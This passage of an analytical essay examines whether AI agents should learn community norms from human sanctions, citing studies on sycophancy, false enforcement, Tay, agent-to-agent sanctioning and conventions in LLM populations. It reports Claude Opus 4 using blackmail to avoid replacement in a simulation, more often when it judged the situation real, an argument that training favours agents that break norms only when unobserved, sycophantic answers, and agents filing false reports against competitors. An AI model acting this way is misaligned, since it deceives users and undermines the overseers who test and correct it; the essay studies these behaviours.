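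More recent models are still sycophantic, though instructions can reduce this considerably. *FIGS* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gave sycophantic responses in 107 of 390 cases with an ordinary prompt but in only 12 with a prompt that stressed facts. For Claude Fable 5.1, the number fell from 190 of 386 to 28. But the factual prompt also made every model more likely to withhold support when the user deserved it. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 41.8% of such cases, up from 5.5%. An agent that disregarded approval altogether would presumably make more mistakes of this kind, and would also lose a source of information about norms.

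### Whether a group is harder to flatter

A group's sanctions might be more reliable than a user's ratings because the people judging an answer need not be the people it flatters. One benchmark that Yang and colleagues used applies this idea to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It counts a model's answer as sycophantic if the answer absolves a poster whom the community judged to be at fault. It also presents some conflicts from both sides to test whether the model's answers absolve both parties.

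The number of people judging an assistant's answer matters less than whether they are third parties. OpenAI's ratings came from many users, but each user was rating an answer to their own question. If a million people each approve of being flattered, adding up their ratings only makes flattery look better justified. A bystander who sees an assistant encourage someone's pointless quarrel has less reason to approve than the person being encouraged. But most chatbot conversations are private, so no bystander is present to object.

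A group can also enjoy flattery. Reddit moderators removed opposing political views, so an agent that sought their approval would learn to repeat each community's politics. The whole group's approval would then be no better a guide to the truth than one user's.

Group norms may nonetheless help an agent resist pressure from an individual. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that 17 models abandoned their original position on 5.3% to 55.7% of topics. The paper speculates that models keep their position when it reflects a widely shared norm. If so, an agent that knows a community's standards well might be less likely to give in to one member who wants an exception.

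### Sanctions as information

Supporters of learning from sanctions can reply that an agent can treat sanctions and approval as evidence about the norm, rather than as losses to avoid and rewards to collect. The newcomer at the club could conclude from a scolding that members object to red coats, then leave its red coat at home even on evenings when nobody is at the door. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer received the group's refusals as text in its context window, and they did not change its weights.

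This reply separates learning what the norm is from having a reason to follow it. Sanctions can help an agent learn the norm, but unless pattern completion alone is enough, the reason to follow it has to come from somewhere else, such as the operator's instructions or the agent's earlier training.

Sanctions also show when a group enforces its norms. An agent that learned a norm from members' scolding could just as easily learn that they scold nobody after midnight.

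Whether an agent uses this knowledge to comply or to avoid getting caught depends partly on its training. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards can only teach an agent to treat a norm as a penalty to weigh against other rewards. They imagine an agent negotiating a deal by email that could rescue the deal by forwarding a confidential message. If the leak is detected during training, the agent loses reward. If it isn't, the agent closes the deal and earns more than one that keeps the secret. Training therefore tends to favour agents that keep secrets only when a leak would be detected.

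On this view, putting information about norms in the context window doesn't solve the problem, because training has already shaped how the model responds to that information. But Baum and colleagues describe a tendency, and don't claim that every trained model will comply selectively. The strength of the tendency depends on how often an unnoticed violation is the only way to succeed in training. Parents, too, can punish only what they notice, yet many children grow up to be like Martha. Children learn differently from models in many ways, but their example suggests that punishing only the violations that are noticed doesn't always lead to selective compliance.

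Developers can also train a model on examples of good conduct or on documents that explain norms. Baum and colleagues accept that this method does not penalize violations, but object that such data contain nothing about how people act when unnoticed. That seems too strong, since stories often describe what people do when they are alone. Still, a model trained on such stories may not behave like the people in them.

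The evidence from tests is hard to interpret. In one simulation that Baum and colleagues discuss, Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. After training on documents about their principles and on fiction about ethical AI, later models reportedly never used blackmail in this simulation. They may have accepted the norm against blackmail, or they may have become better at recognising the test.

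For norms that no gain should outweigh, Baum and colleagues would remove the forbidden option, for instance by denying the agent access to a file. This works only if somebody can specify the violation in advance, and developers can't do that for the local norms that an agent has to learn from sanctions. *Norms at a Price* (2026), an earlier version of the argument, leaves more open-ended norms to the agent's dispositions and to oversight. But many local norms are also minor enough that it is tolerable for an agent to break them when the gain outweighs the sanction. A robot that sometimes moves a resident's usual chair while everyone is at lunch does little harm. Searching the resident's drawers would be much worse, but the robot's developer would know that without seeing residents frown, and could forbid it before the robot arrived.

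## Whose disapproval should count

An agent that accepts a group's norms will keep to them even when nobody is watching, which is good only if the norms are good. Suppose people in a small town shun couples who marry across caste lines, along with anyone who helps them. An AI agent that takes bookings for the town's only wedding hall accepts one from such a couple, and within days other customers cancel and the florist stops answering its messages. If the agent has normative competence, it will work out that accepting the booking caused this, and it will falsely tell the next such couple that the hall is full.

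The agent has learned the norm correctly, but it has no evidence that it should turn the couple away. Facts about what people do never imply, on their own, what anyone should do, a point usually credited to David Hume. Supporters of learning from sanctions therefore need a further premise, such as that norms generally benefit the groups that enforce them, that norms reflect what the members want, or that overruling a group does more harm than good.

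### Norms that benefit nobody

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, used a mathematical model to show that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, whether or not it helps anyone. An agent that obeys sanctions without asking what they are for may therefore learn norms that benefit no one.

Any such model has to explain why people punish at all. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing takes effort and the whole group shares the benefit, so members who keep the rule but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. One solution is for the group to punish those members too. Suppose a member loses 2 points by keeping a rule, 1 by punishing an offender, and 10 if the group punishes them. Each member then does best to keep the rule (losing 2 instead of 10) and to punish offenders (losing 1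 instead of 10).

The numbers are the same whether the rule is to share food or to shun couples from different castes. If the rule benefits nobody, every member is 2 points worse off than without it, but nobody gains by being the first to stop. Gintis (2001) similarly concludes in *The Puzzle of Prosociality* that norms can be stable even when they make both individuals and their group worse off.

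These models show what can happen, but not how often it does. Groups with ruinous norms may lose members or decide to change their rules, and many odd customs, such as adding ash to maize, do some good. But an agent can't tell a useful norm from a harmful one by how reliably people punish violations.

### Who is behind a sanction

Many norms benefit some members at the expense of others. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, a group can ignore wrongs against people whose help it doesn't need. Power also affects whose disapproval an agent notices. The wedding hall's best customers can ruin it by cancelling, while a couple it turns away can do little but complain, and may be afraid to. An agent that judged disapproval by its consequences would therefore favor the powerful.

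Counting the people who object would not solve the problem either, because some of them may be pretending. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, list bans on marriage between castes among the norms that people may support in public and question in private. They suggest that people who comply reluctantly worry that others will see through them, and criticise those who break the norm in order to look sincere.

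In the first of three experiments, 51 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups came from the same bottle, and the third contained the same wine with added vinegar. Each student first saw ratings from four other tasters, all simulated by a computer. The four praised one of the identical wines and, on average, rated the other below the wine with vinegar. A fifth simulated taster, who went after the student, gave the identical wines the same rating. The students then graded the other tasters' ability, either publicly or anonymously.

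Just over half of the students followed the majority in rating one of the two identical wines above the other. These students gave the majority better grades than the dissenter when grading in public, but favored the dissenter when grading anonymously.

The second experiment used a deliberately meaningless passage that 76 students believed a Harvard professor had written. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, where an A counts as 4. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Students who had praised the passage again favoured the majority over a dissenter in public, but graded both about equally in private.

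In the third experiment, 45 students guessed the true opinion of someone who had praised the passage in a group. Their average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if that person had also given a critic of the passage a low grade, and 6.31 if not, so punishing a dissenter made the praise more believable.

Rating a stranger's taste in wine is very different from shunning a neighbour. The rating took no effort, and the students had reason to doubt their own judgment. When the majority in a pilot study preferred the wine with vinegar to an untainted one, students refused to go along. People may therefore be less willing to enforce a view they are sure is wrong, although the threat of being shunned is much stronger than anything the students faced. Observers are not always fooled, either. *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2019) cites accounts of audiences who readily suspect that people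 are enforcing a norm to hide their own violations.

False enforcement could be a particular problem where an agent depends most on local sanctions. In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Centola, Willer and Macy simulated populications in which a few fanatics supported a norm that the vast majority opposed. When everyone could see everyone else, the norm never took over. When people could see only their immediate neighbours, it could take hold locally and then spread. Adding links between distant people made this less likely. Surprisingly, adding more fanatics did too.

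The agent at the wedding hall may therefore have learned the ban from people who would be relieved if it ended. The cancellations were good evidence of what would happen if it took another such booking, but poor evidence of what residents wanted. An anonymous poll would be a better way to find that out. If it found that most people privately opposed the ban, the agent would learn that its own compliance was helping to hide their opposition.

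### False signals from outside

Some people may approve or disapprove only to mislead the agent. In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* (2016) quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. According to the BBC's report *Tay*, Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours and blamed a coordinated attack by a small subset of people.

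Tay is an imperfect example of an agent learning bad norms. The technology site Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they said, and that some of the hateful posts came from such requests, so Tay need not have learned anything from them. But the same attack would work on an agent that did learn from approval. A few hundred users could praise its slurs and scold it for being polite, and an agent that simply learned from its users would have no reason to ignore them.

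An operator could tell the agent to count only disapproval from established members and to discount sudden bursts of similar reactions. That would probably stop many attacks. It could also lead the agent to ignore reformers, because residents campaigning against the marriage ban might look like a small, coordinated group whose views differed from the town's.

### When groups disapprove of different things

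Genuine members can also send conflicting signals. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to interpret for patients who don't speak the doctor's language. The clinic's managers complain when appointments overrun. The interpreting profession, whose standards the agent is supposed to meet, condemns leaving anything out. A seriously ill patient winces at blunt statements because people where he grew up approach bad news gradually.

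The agent can satisfy any two of the managers, the profession and the patient. A quick, blunt and complete translation would suit the managers and the profession. A short, vague one would suit the managers and the patient. A gentle, complete one would suit the profession and the patient, but the appointment would overrun.

The gentle, complete translation is surely best, because it matters more that the patient understands his illness than that the next appointment starts on time. The managers are entitled to decide how long appointments should normally last, but not to keep a patient from learning what the doctor said. If the agent went by the number of sanctions, it would follow the managers, because they deal with it every day, whereas this patient may come only once and other interpreters are not in the room.

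Hadfield and colleagues describe how societies divide authority in this way. Under the US Constitution, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children. Leibo and colleagues want something similar for AI, with defined responsibilities for users, app developers, platforms and regulators. An agent can't work out this division from sanctions alone, because groups often punish behavior they have no authority over. Somebody has to decide where each group's authority ends, and the 2025 paper leaves open who.

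### The danger of imposing one set of values

Leibo and colleagues defend their approach mainly by arguing that giving every AI the same values would be worse. They do not claim that everything a group punishes is wrong. They accept that better evidence can resolve some disagreements, but not those that come from incompatible ways of life. For example, one society may think it fair to divide things equally, and another to divide them according to need, effort or rank.

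Leibo and colleagues think people in such societies can live together because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People obey a ruling they dislike because they accept the court's authority, fear the state, benefit from the system as a whole or are simply used to it. An AI built around one vision of the good would lack this acceptance. Its developers would be treating everyone who disagreed as mistaken, which the researchers consider potentially coercive. They expect people to resist such systems and lose trust in institutions, which would make it harder to develop powerful AI carefully.

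Coercion is a real risk, particularly if a few companies supply most of the world's AI. But the same argument counts against deferring to the town. The couple who want to marry are residents too, and they disagree with their neighbours. An agent that turns them away also imposes one set of values on people who reject it, though on a smaller scale. Lasting disagreement is a reason to limit the power of any single authority, including a local majority.

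Leibo and colleagues reject the charge of relativism and call their position pragmatism. They say that societies can defend certain principles, such as the condemnation of war crimes, because these protect people's ability to live together, even if the principles are not timeless truths. That rules out some atrocities, but its implications for the wedding hall are less clear. Turning the couple away may keep the peace, and a town that has frightened everyone into accepting the ban could be very stable. The researchers say they also want communities to flourish. To use this against the ban, they would need to say whose flourishing counts and how much, and they expect people to keep disagreeing about questions of that kind.

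One of their own examples shows that a wider authority can sometimes be right to overrule a local one. They mention the federal enforcement of desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education* as a case of people obeying a law they disliked because the state had the power to enforce it. An agent that had learned from the reactions of white residents in a segregated town would have learned to exclude Black children from the white school.

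### Objections and replies

Leibo and colleagues also posted a version of the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. One commenter objected that the paper misunderstood Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that pursues what humanity would wish for if people knew more. The commenter said such an AI would act only where people's values already agree, and would not force them to agree. Leibo replied that somebody has to estimate where values agree and will do so from inside their own culture, so the result would look just like forced agreement to someone from another culture.

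This is a good reason to distrust any quick list of universal values. It doesn't show that all such lists are equally bad, since someone can ask people in many cultures and revise the list. The same objection applies to the researchers' own plan, because somebody would have to choose the fundamental safety limits that the company supplying a general model would keep in place.

Another commenter suggested judging feedback procedures by whether people would, in hindsight, prefer the outcome to the alternatives. Someone replied that people can't coordinate around something they will know only in hindsight, and that some groups would feel any estimate misrepresented them. The commenter answered that the test was for choosing between outcomes that involved similar levels of coordination. That use seems reasonable. Residents might be unable to agree on the marriage ban now, but people in towns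 that have already dropped such a ban could say whether they regret it.

The sharpest criticism, about catastrophic risk, came from a commenter who expected AI to outthink humanity within a decade and said that discussing how to make chatbots polite missed the point. Leibo replied that rudeness is just a common sign today of an AI acting inappropriately, and that the same kind of failure could do far more harm as people give AIs more authority to make decisions. He expects lessons from moderating chatbots to carry over. When the commenter raised biological risks, Leibo responded that nothing in the argument showed why humanity needed a single objective. He conceded that a speculative remark about the future in the group's longer paper didn't follow from its theory.

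In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues expect some AIs to seek power, as some people do, and think the greatest danger is that one AI, group or alliance will gain so much power that nobody can restrain it. They would therefore focus more on institutions that monitor and sanction powerful actors than on perfecting each AI's motives. They add that preventing extinction is a political problem, because countries and companies may wait for others to act first or leave the expensive precautions to somebody else.

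This is a useful account of why precautions might fail, but sanctions work only while people can still impose them on the agent. The researchers recognise that a powerful AI might manipulate or ignore feedback. They say that feedback should come from many independent sources and become stronger under attack, but they do not explain how to build a system that achieves this. Learning from sanctions also requires somebody to make a mistake and others to react. With an engineered pandemic, the reaction to the first mistake could come too late, so an agent would need a fixed prohibition from the start.

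Another commenter liked the idea of communities living together despite their differences, but said that some practices are moral atrocities even if a community considers them essential to its culture. Leibo did not address this in his replies. The paper's remark about war crimes comes closest to an answer, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do about lesser injustices.

### Limits that no group can change

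The simplest remedy for an unjust norm is a limit that no community can override. Developers could train every copy of a model never to discriminate against people because of their caste. The agent at the wedding hall would then take the couple's booking, however many customers cancelled. The limit would not depend on residents admitting what they privately thought, and a coordinated group of strangers could not use praise to make the agent abandon it.

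Deciding what the limits should be is harder. Almost everyone would accept a ban on helping to commit murder, but that would not help the couple. Banning every kind of unequal treatment would help them, but it would also decide cases that divide people within the same country. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They think a healthy society often has to find ways of managing such claims rather than rejecting them. They also warn that even minimal limits reflect the morality of whoever designs them. That is true, but it doesn't by itself make a rule against caste discrimination mistaken.

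The agent could still use what it had learned from the town's sanctions. It would know how residents treat such couples, so it might keep their names off the hall's public calendar and warn them before sharing the date with a florist. An agent that knew only the fixed limit could take the booking and put the couple in danger.

### Standards for each role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI should satisfy the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. They argue that it should meet standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already do something like this without admitting it, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers apply criteria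 for a good assistant.

For someone who takes bookings, a sensible standard would be to offer available dates to anyone who accepts the published terms and to keep customers' details private. The agent could follow this without taking a position on caste, just as a hotel clerk doesn't have to approve of the guests. A standard based on the role would also suit the interpreter, whose job is to pass on what the doctor says.

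But residents might insist that a respectable wedding hall has always refused such couples, and that this is part of the role. The outcome then depends on how the stakeholders negotiate the standard. If all of them must agree, the couple and their opponents can each veto the other's preferred standard. If a majority is enough, the couple will probably lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm despite people's differences. That favours the couple, who gain nothing from being excluded, but then the principle of mutual benefit would protect them regardless of what the negotiators decided.

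### Bodies that decide for a community

Hadfield and colleagues propose new bodies called Model Specification Institutions to tell agents how a community classifies an act. Such a body might convene a citizens' assembly, a panel of experts or an online jury. Its members would write a document setting out the community's standards, then produce examples and scoring models that developers could use to train agents. An agent still unsure during a task could send the body a question and get an answer from a human jury or from a program that predicts the jury's verdict. The researchers propose checking the program regularly against real juries. They also insist that democratic procedures, not AI companies, should determine who sits on these bodies.

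The couple's chances would depend on which body had authority. A local association of wedding halls could set up a body that wrote the ban into its standards. A national body, bound by a law against caste discrimination, would presumably forbid the ban. Hadfield and colleagues say that a democratic order should reflect everyone's equal worth and dignity, so they would have grounds to prefer the national body, but they would then be relying on a fixed limit of their own.

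If a local jury voted in secret, residents who shun such couples in public might vote to let them marry in the hall, just as the students in the wine experiment graded the dissenter more kindly when nobody could see their grades. A jury that debated and voted in public could easily produce more false enforcement. If most residents sincerely supported the ban, though, a secret vote would only confirm it.

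Leibo and colleagues suggest letting communities shape the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. A community could do this by fine-tuning a general model on its own examples of good and bad conduct. This works well for a comedy forum, where anyone who dislikes the result can go to another one. But the town has only one wedding hall. Whoever chose the examples would control what the agent did there, and a couple it rejected might have no written rule to challenge and nobody to appeal to. With a Model Specification Institution, there would at least be a public document that people could dispute.

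For the marriage ban, a fixed limit is the best of these remedies because it protects the couple even if their neighbours sincerely want them excluded. A public body that hears both sides and can change its mind is better suited to the baker's case. The agent needs neither remedy to decide how late the band may play, and could reasonably learn that from the neighbours' complaints.

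## What happens when agents enforce norms too

The case for learning from sanctions assumes that people do the sanctioning and agents do the learning. This assumption is less likely to hold as agents take over more buying, selling and moderating. For example, the florist who stopped answering the wedding hall's agent may also use an agent, and that agent may have stopped replying only because it detected the other cancellations.

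### Sanctions in one direction and in both

Leibo and colleagues begin with one-way sanctioning, in which people correct agents but agents don't correct people. The agent learns when members of its community object to its behaviour and when it sees them object to each other's. The researchers would rather have software recognise the signals a community already uses, such as a sharp reply or a user abandoning the conversation, than rely on approval and disapproval buttons. Buttons would be the simplest design, but they think buttons would miss too much. To guard against attacks like the one on Tay, an agent could learn a new norm but wait to act on it until developers had tested it.

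Someone still has to correct a forum's shared agent. Every member benefits from the agent, so each has a reason to leave that work to others. Leibo and colleagues expect the trust that sanctioners earn to solve only part of this problem.

In two-way sanctioning, agents also correct people. Chatbots already do this to some extent by refusing requests, and a chatbot might lightly scold a user who asks how to cheat in an exam. Leibo and colleagues also imagine an artificial teacher that reprimands disruptive children. They suggest that a companion chatbot should sometimes object to its user's extremist jokes, since the user might take silence as permission.

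They worry most about whether people would accept such corrections as legitimate. A government could order every chatbot to correct impolite speech, which they find rather dystopian, though they think some other societies might not. They say that, at the very least, somebody would have to set up a system of governance to decide what agents may sanction.

Groups could also consist only of machines, which might sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or a network. If these machines made occasional mistakes when copying human norms, altered norms that made communication more efficient would tend to spread. Leibo and colleagues warn that the machines' norms could drift away from human values, which would be dangerous if people had no way to sanction the machines. They think machine-only societies are unlikely on Earth because human institutions are so well established,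 and they expect societies that mix humans and machines instead.

### Refusing to deal with violators

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and colleagues argue that agents must take part in third-party sanctioning. Laws work partly because ordinary people refuse to do business with those who break them. If agents replace those people and never refuse anyone, violators have less to lose.

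Suppose a supplier makes a profit of 1 from each of 100 shops and could save 30 by ignoring a court order. If 40 of the shops would drop a supplier that defied a court, it would lose 40 by ignoring the order, so it does better to obey. Now suppose agents that consider only price and quality take over purchasing at half the shops, including 20 of those 40. Only 20 shops would still drop the supplier, so it would gain 10 by defying the court. This happens even though the agents have broken no rule and the remaining human buyers are as strict as before.

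The shops' owners may be happy with this arrangement, because a shop that drops a cheap supplier pays more, while every shop benefits if suppliers obey the courts. Some evidence suggests that agents can reason their way into leaving such burdens to others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional language models contributed 69% to 94% of what they could to the common fund. OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reason at length before answering, contributed only 27% to 63% and explicitly argued for free-riding. A model that leaves contributing to others might well leave punishing to them too.

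Hadfield and colleagues reply that an agent known for ignoring court orders or taking bribes could lose business itself. A legislature could also require agents to refuse certain partners, much as it requires banks to refuse criminals.

Deciding whom to refuse is harder. In the essay, the retailer's agent selects suppliers and has instructions to consider price, quality and reliability. It faces five situations, and the details of each vary.

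| Situation | Details that vary |
|---|---|
| A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier | The supplier allegedly opposed the official's re-election, treated workers unfairly or insulted a wealthy resident |
| A long-standing supplier is in trouble over unpaid taxes | Many people accuse it online, a lower court finds it guilty, or it has merely expressed political support for not paying |
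| A supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants its money before it delivers | The supplier can't afford to lose the retailer, or the retailer can't afford to lose the supplier |
| A salesperson sends emails containing negative remarks | The remarks are about a racial group or a political party |
| A supplier that delivered late wants a new contract | It offers a lower price, a false report about a competitor, or cryptocurrency for the agent itself |

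In the tax case, the court's finding is the best reason to refuse. Other buyers can see it too and respond to the same decision. Online accusations may be false, and dropping a supplier for its opinion about taxes would punish speech. In the small-claims case, the violator is the retailer that employs the agent. An agent that enforced norms only against outsiders could use the retailer's size to put off paying a small supplier indefinitely. The agent should at least tell the retailer that the judgment is valid.

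Hadfield and colleagues leave it to each community to decide whether agents should react to opinions expressed in a salesperson's emails. One community might want agents to react to racial insults but not to criticism of a political party, while another might consider all such opinions irrelevant to buying goods. When the answer is unclear, an agent could consult a Model Specification Institution. The researchers rule out agents that press their trading partners not to support a particular party, because agents are not citizens with political views of their own.

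### Mistakes that every copy makes

Suppose ten buyers each have a 5% chance of wrongly dropping an honest supplier. The chance that all ten drop it is about one in 10 trillion if they judge independently, but 5% if they are copies of one model that all reach the same verdict. A single mistake could then lose the supplier all ten customers instead of one and put it out of business.

Models may also be too harsh. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai et al., 2025) compared 4,068 agents, built on four models, with 1,017 people. Each saw someone divide 30 points with another person and could give up some of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as punishing required more of their points. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The number of points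 they had to give up also influenced them less than it influenced people. Asking the models to report their emotions made them punish more.

Reasoning models weighed the cost more like people do, and newer models may have better judgement. But if a widely used model behaved like this in a market, nearly everybody could respond to a trivial offence in almost the same way as to a serious one.

The details of a model's instructions could also matter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights. In one game, a player could accept a share of 100 points or reject it. In one version of that game, rejecting always earned 40 points, so it made sense to reject anything lower. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, used the right cutoff. In a different game, swapping the order of two listed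 actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. A similar edit to a purchasing agent's instructions could change how thousands of copies treat the same supplier.

Agents can abuse sanctions too. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Agents could report one another for breaking stated norms, and under the simplest scheme, a single report removed its target. In some simulations, half the agents used a model fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the simplest scheme removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because overfishing harmed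 them as well.

Checking the reports and tracking each reporter's reliability both helped. A scheme that did both, and penalised repeated false reports increasingly heavily, came first or second in 11 of 12 tests. But it needed someone to judge which reports were true. Ye and Steinhardt could use another model for this because they had written the norms down, but reports are harder to check when the norm is unwritten.

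### Accountability and dissent

When a shopkeeper turns away a customer, the customer can ask why, argue, and tell the neighbours if the reason is bad. This is harder for a supplier that an AI agent turns away, because the supplier may not know who owns the agent. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring some AI systems to register as legal persons, as corporations do, so that courts could sanction the agent itself when its owner hides behind a foreign company. This would help only if the registered agent had money or permissions to lose, because otherwise its owner could abandon it and register another.

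In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, participants judged it equally appropriate for a person to reject an offer and for a language model to reject it on that person's behalf. But that model was protecting the person it represented, and people might feel differently about a machine that punished them on behalf of the public.

Reliable enforcement would also leave less room for dissent. People often let violations pass, as the Dutch survey found, so someone can try something forbidden and discover that few others mind. A couple who want to marry across caste lines need only one hall and one florist willing to serve them. If every business in town used an agent that enforced the ban on such marriages, the couple might find none, even if most owners privately thought the ban was foolish.

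Agents could also keep a norm in place after people have stopped caring about it. In the groups that Muralidharan and colleagues studied, agents made fewer counterproposals as the rounds went on and increasingly recommended leaving contributions as they were. That was sensible because the rules of the game never changed, but it would be less sensible in a society where people change their minds about norms.

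The opposite danger is that a developer changes a norm overnight. According to Leibo and colleagues, norms change from below, as people gradually copy one another, and from above, through institutions such as courts. A model update would reach as widely as a court ruling, but nobody would have argued the other side. If a few companies supplied most purchasing agents, a handful of employees could change what suppliers everywhere had to do to stay in business.

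### How large a minority has to be

An agent can change what a group does without punishing anyone. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each named a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

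In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their participants had no attachment to the old name, whereas people may defend a real custom. In the researchers' mathematical model, a slightly larger minority could still succeed against such resistance. The experiment also concerned a convention, and the only punishment for a mismatch was lost money. Even so, someone with enough agents could easily supply a committed minority. If 34 agents that never switched position joined a forum of 100 people, they would make up just over a quarter of the members.

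In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with groups of 24 language-model agents. Each agent chose from ten letters and remembered its last five encounters. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Groups using three of the four models settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, and groups using the oldest model took longer.

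The groups also developed preferences that individual agents lacked. When Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, close to chance. By the third encounter, they picked it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they responded to failure. Agents that had tried M and then Q, and mismatched both times, went back to M in 84.8% of cases. Those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. Small differences like this built up until groups settled on M more often than Q. A developer who tested agents individually, before they had interacted, would not have seen this bias.

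Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to groups that had already settled on a letter. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The human figure of about 25% is therefore a poor guide to how easily a group of agents will change its convention.

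Critics have suggested that the models were just reproducing naming experiments from their training data. Bin Tareaf studied similar games and found another possible explanation, that the agents preferred the same names on a list. When each agent saw the list in a different order, seven of eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so a shared order can't explain their results. Neither they nor Centola and colleagues tested mixed groups of people and agents, which matter most for a forum or a market.

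### Learning human standards from mixed sanctions

If agents enforce norms as well as learn them, a newcomer can't assume that disapproval reflects what people think. Suppose each generation of agents learns from the sanctions of the one before and gets 5% of the norms wrong. If nobody corrects the errors, only about 60% of the original norms will remain after ten generations. Even if groups of actors maintain their norms, as Leibo and colleagues conjecture, those norms may no longer be the ones people started with.

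Labelling each sanction as human or machine would help by letting an agent learn only from people, but people also learn from machines. Someone whose chatbot has corrected a phrase for years may start to scold others for using it. The label would correctly identify the scolding as human, even though the standard came from a model. Records from before the agents arrived could reveal such a change, but not whether people would have changed their minds anyway.

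Agents could avoid much of this by refusing to deal with someone only when they can cite a human decision, such as a court order, and by never treating another agent's refusal as evidence of a norm. In the earlier example, if the agents at all 50 shops refused a supplier that defied the court, and the 20 strict human buyers did too, the supplier would lose 70 in profit, far more than the 30 it saved. It would again have good reason to obey, and could appeal if the ruling was wrong. People would still have to enforce norms that no court or other public body has ruled on.
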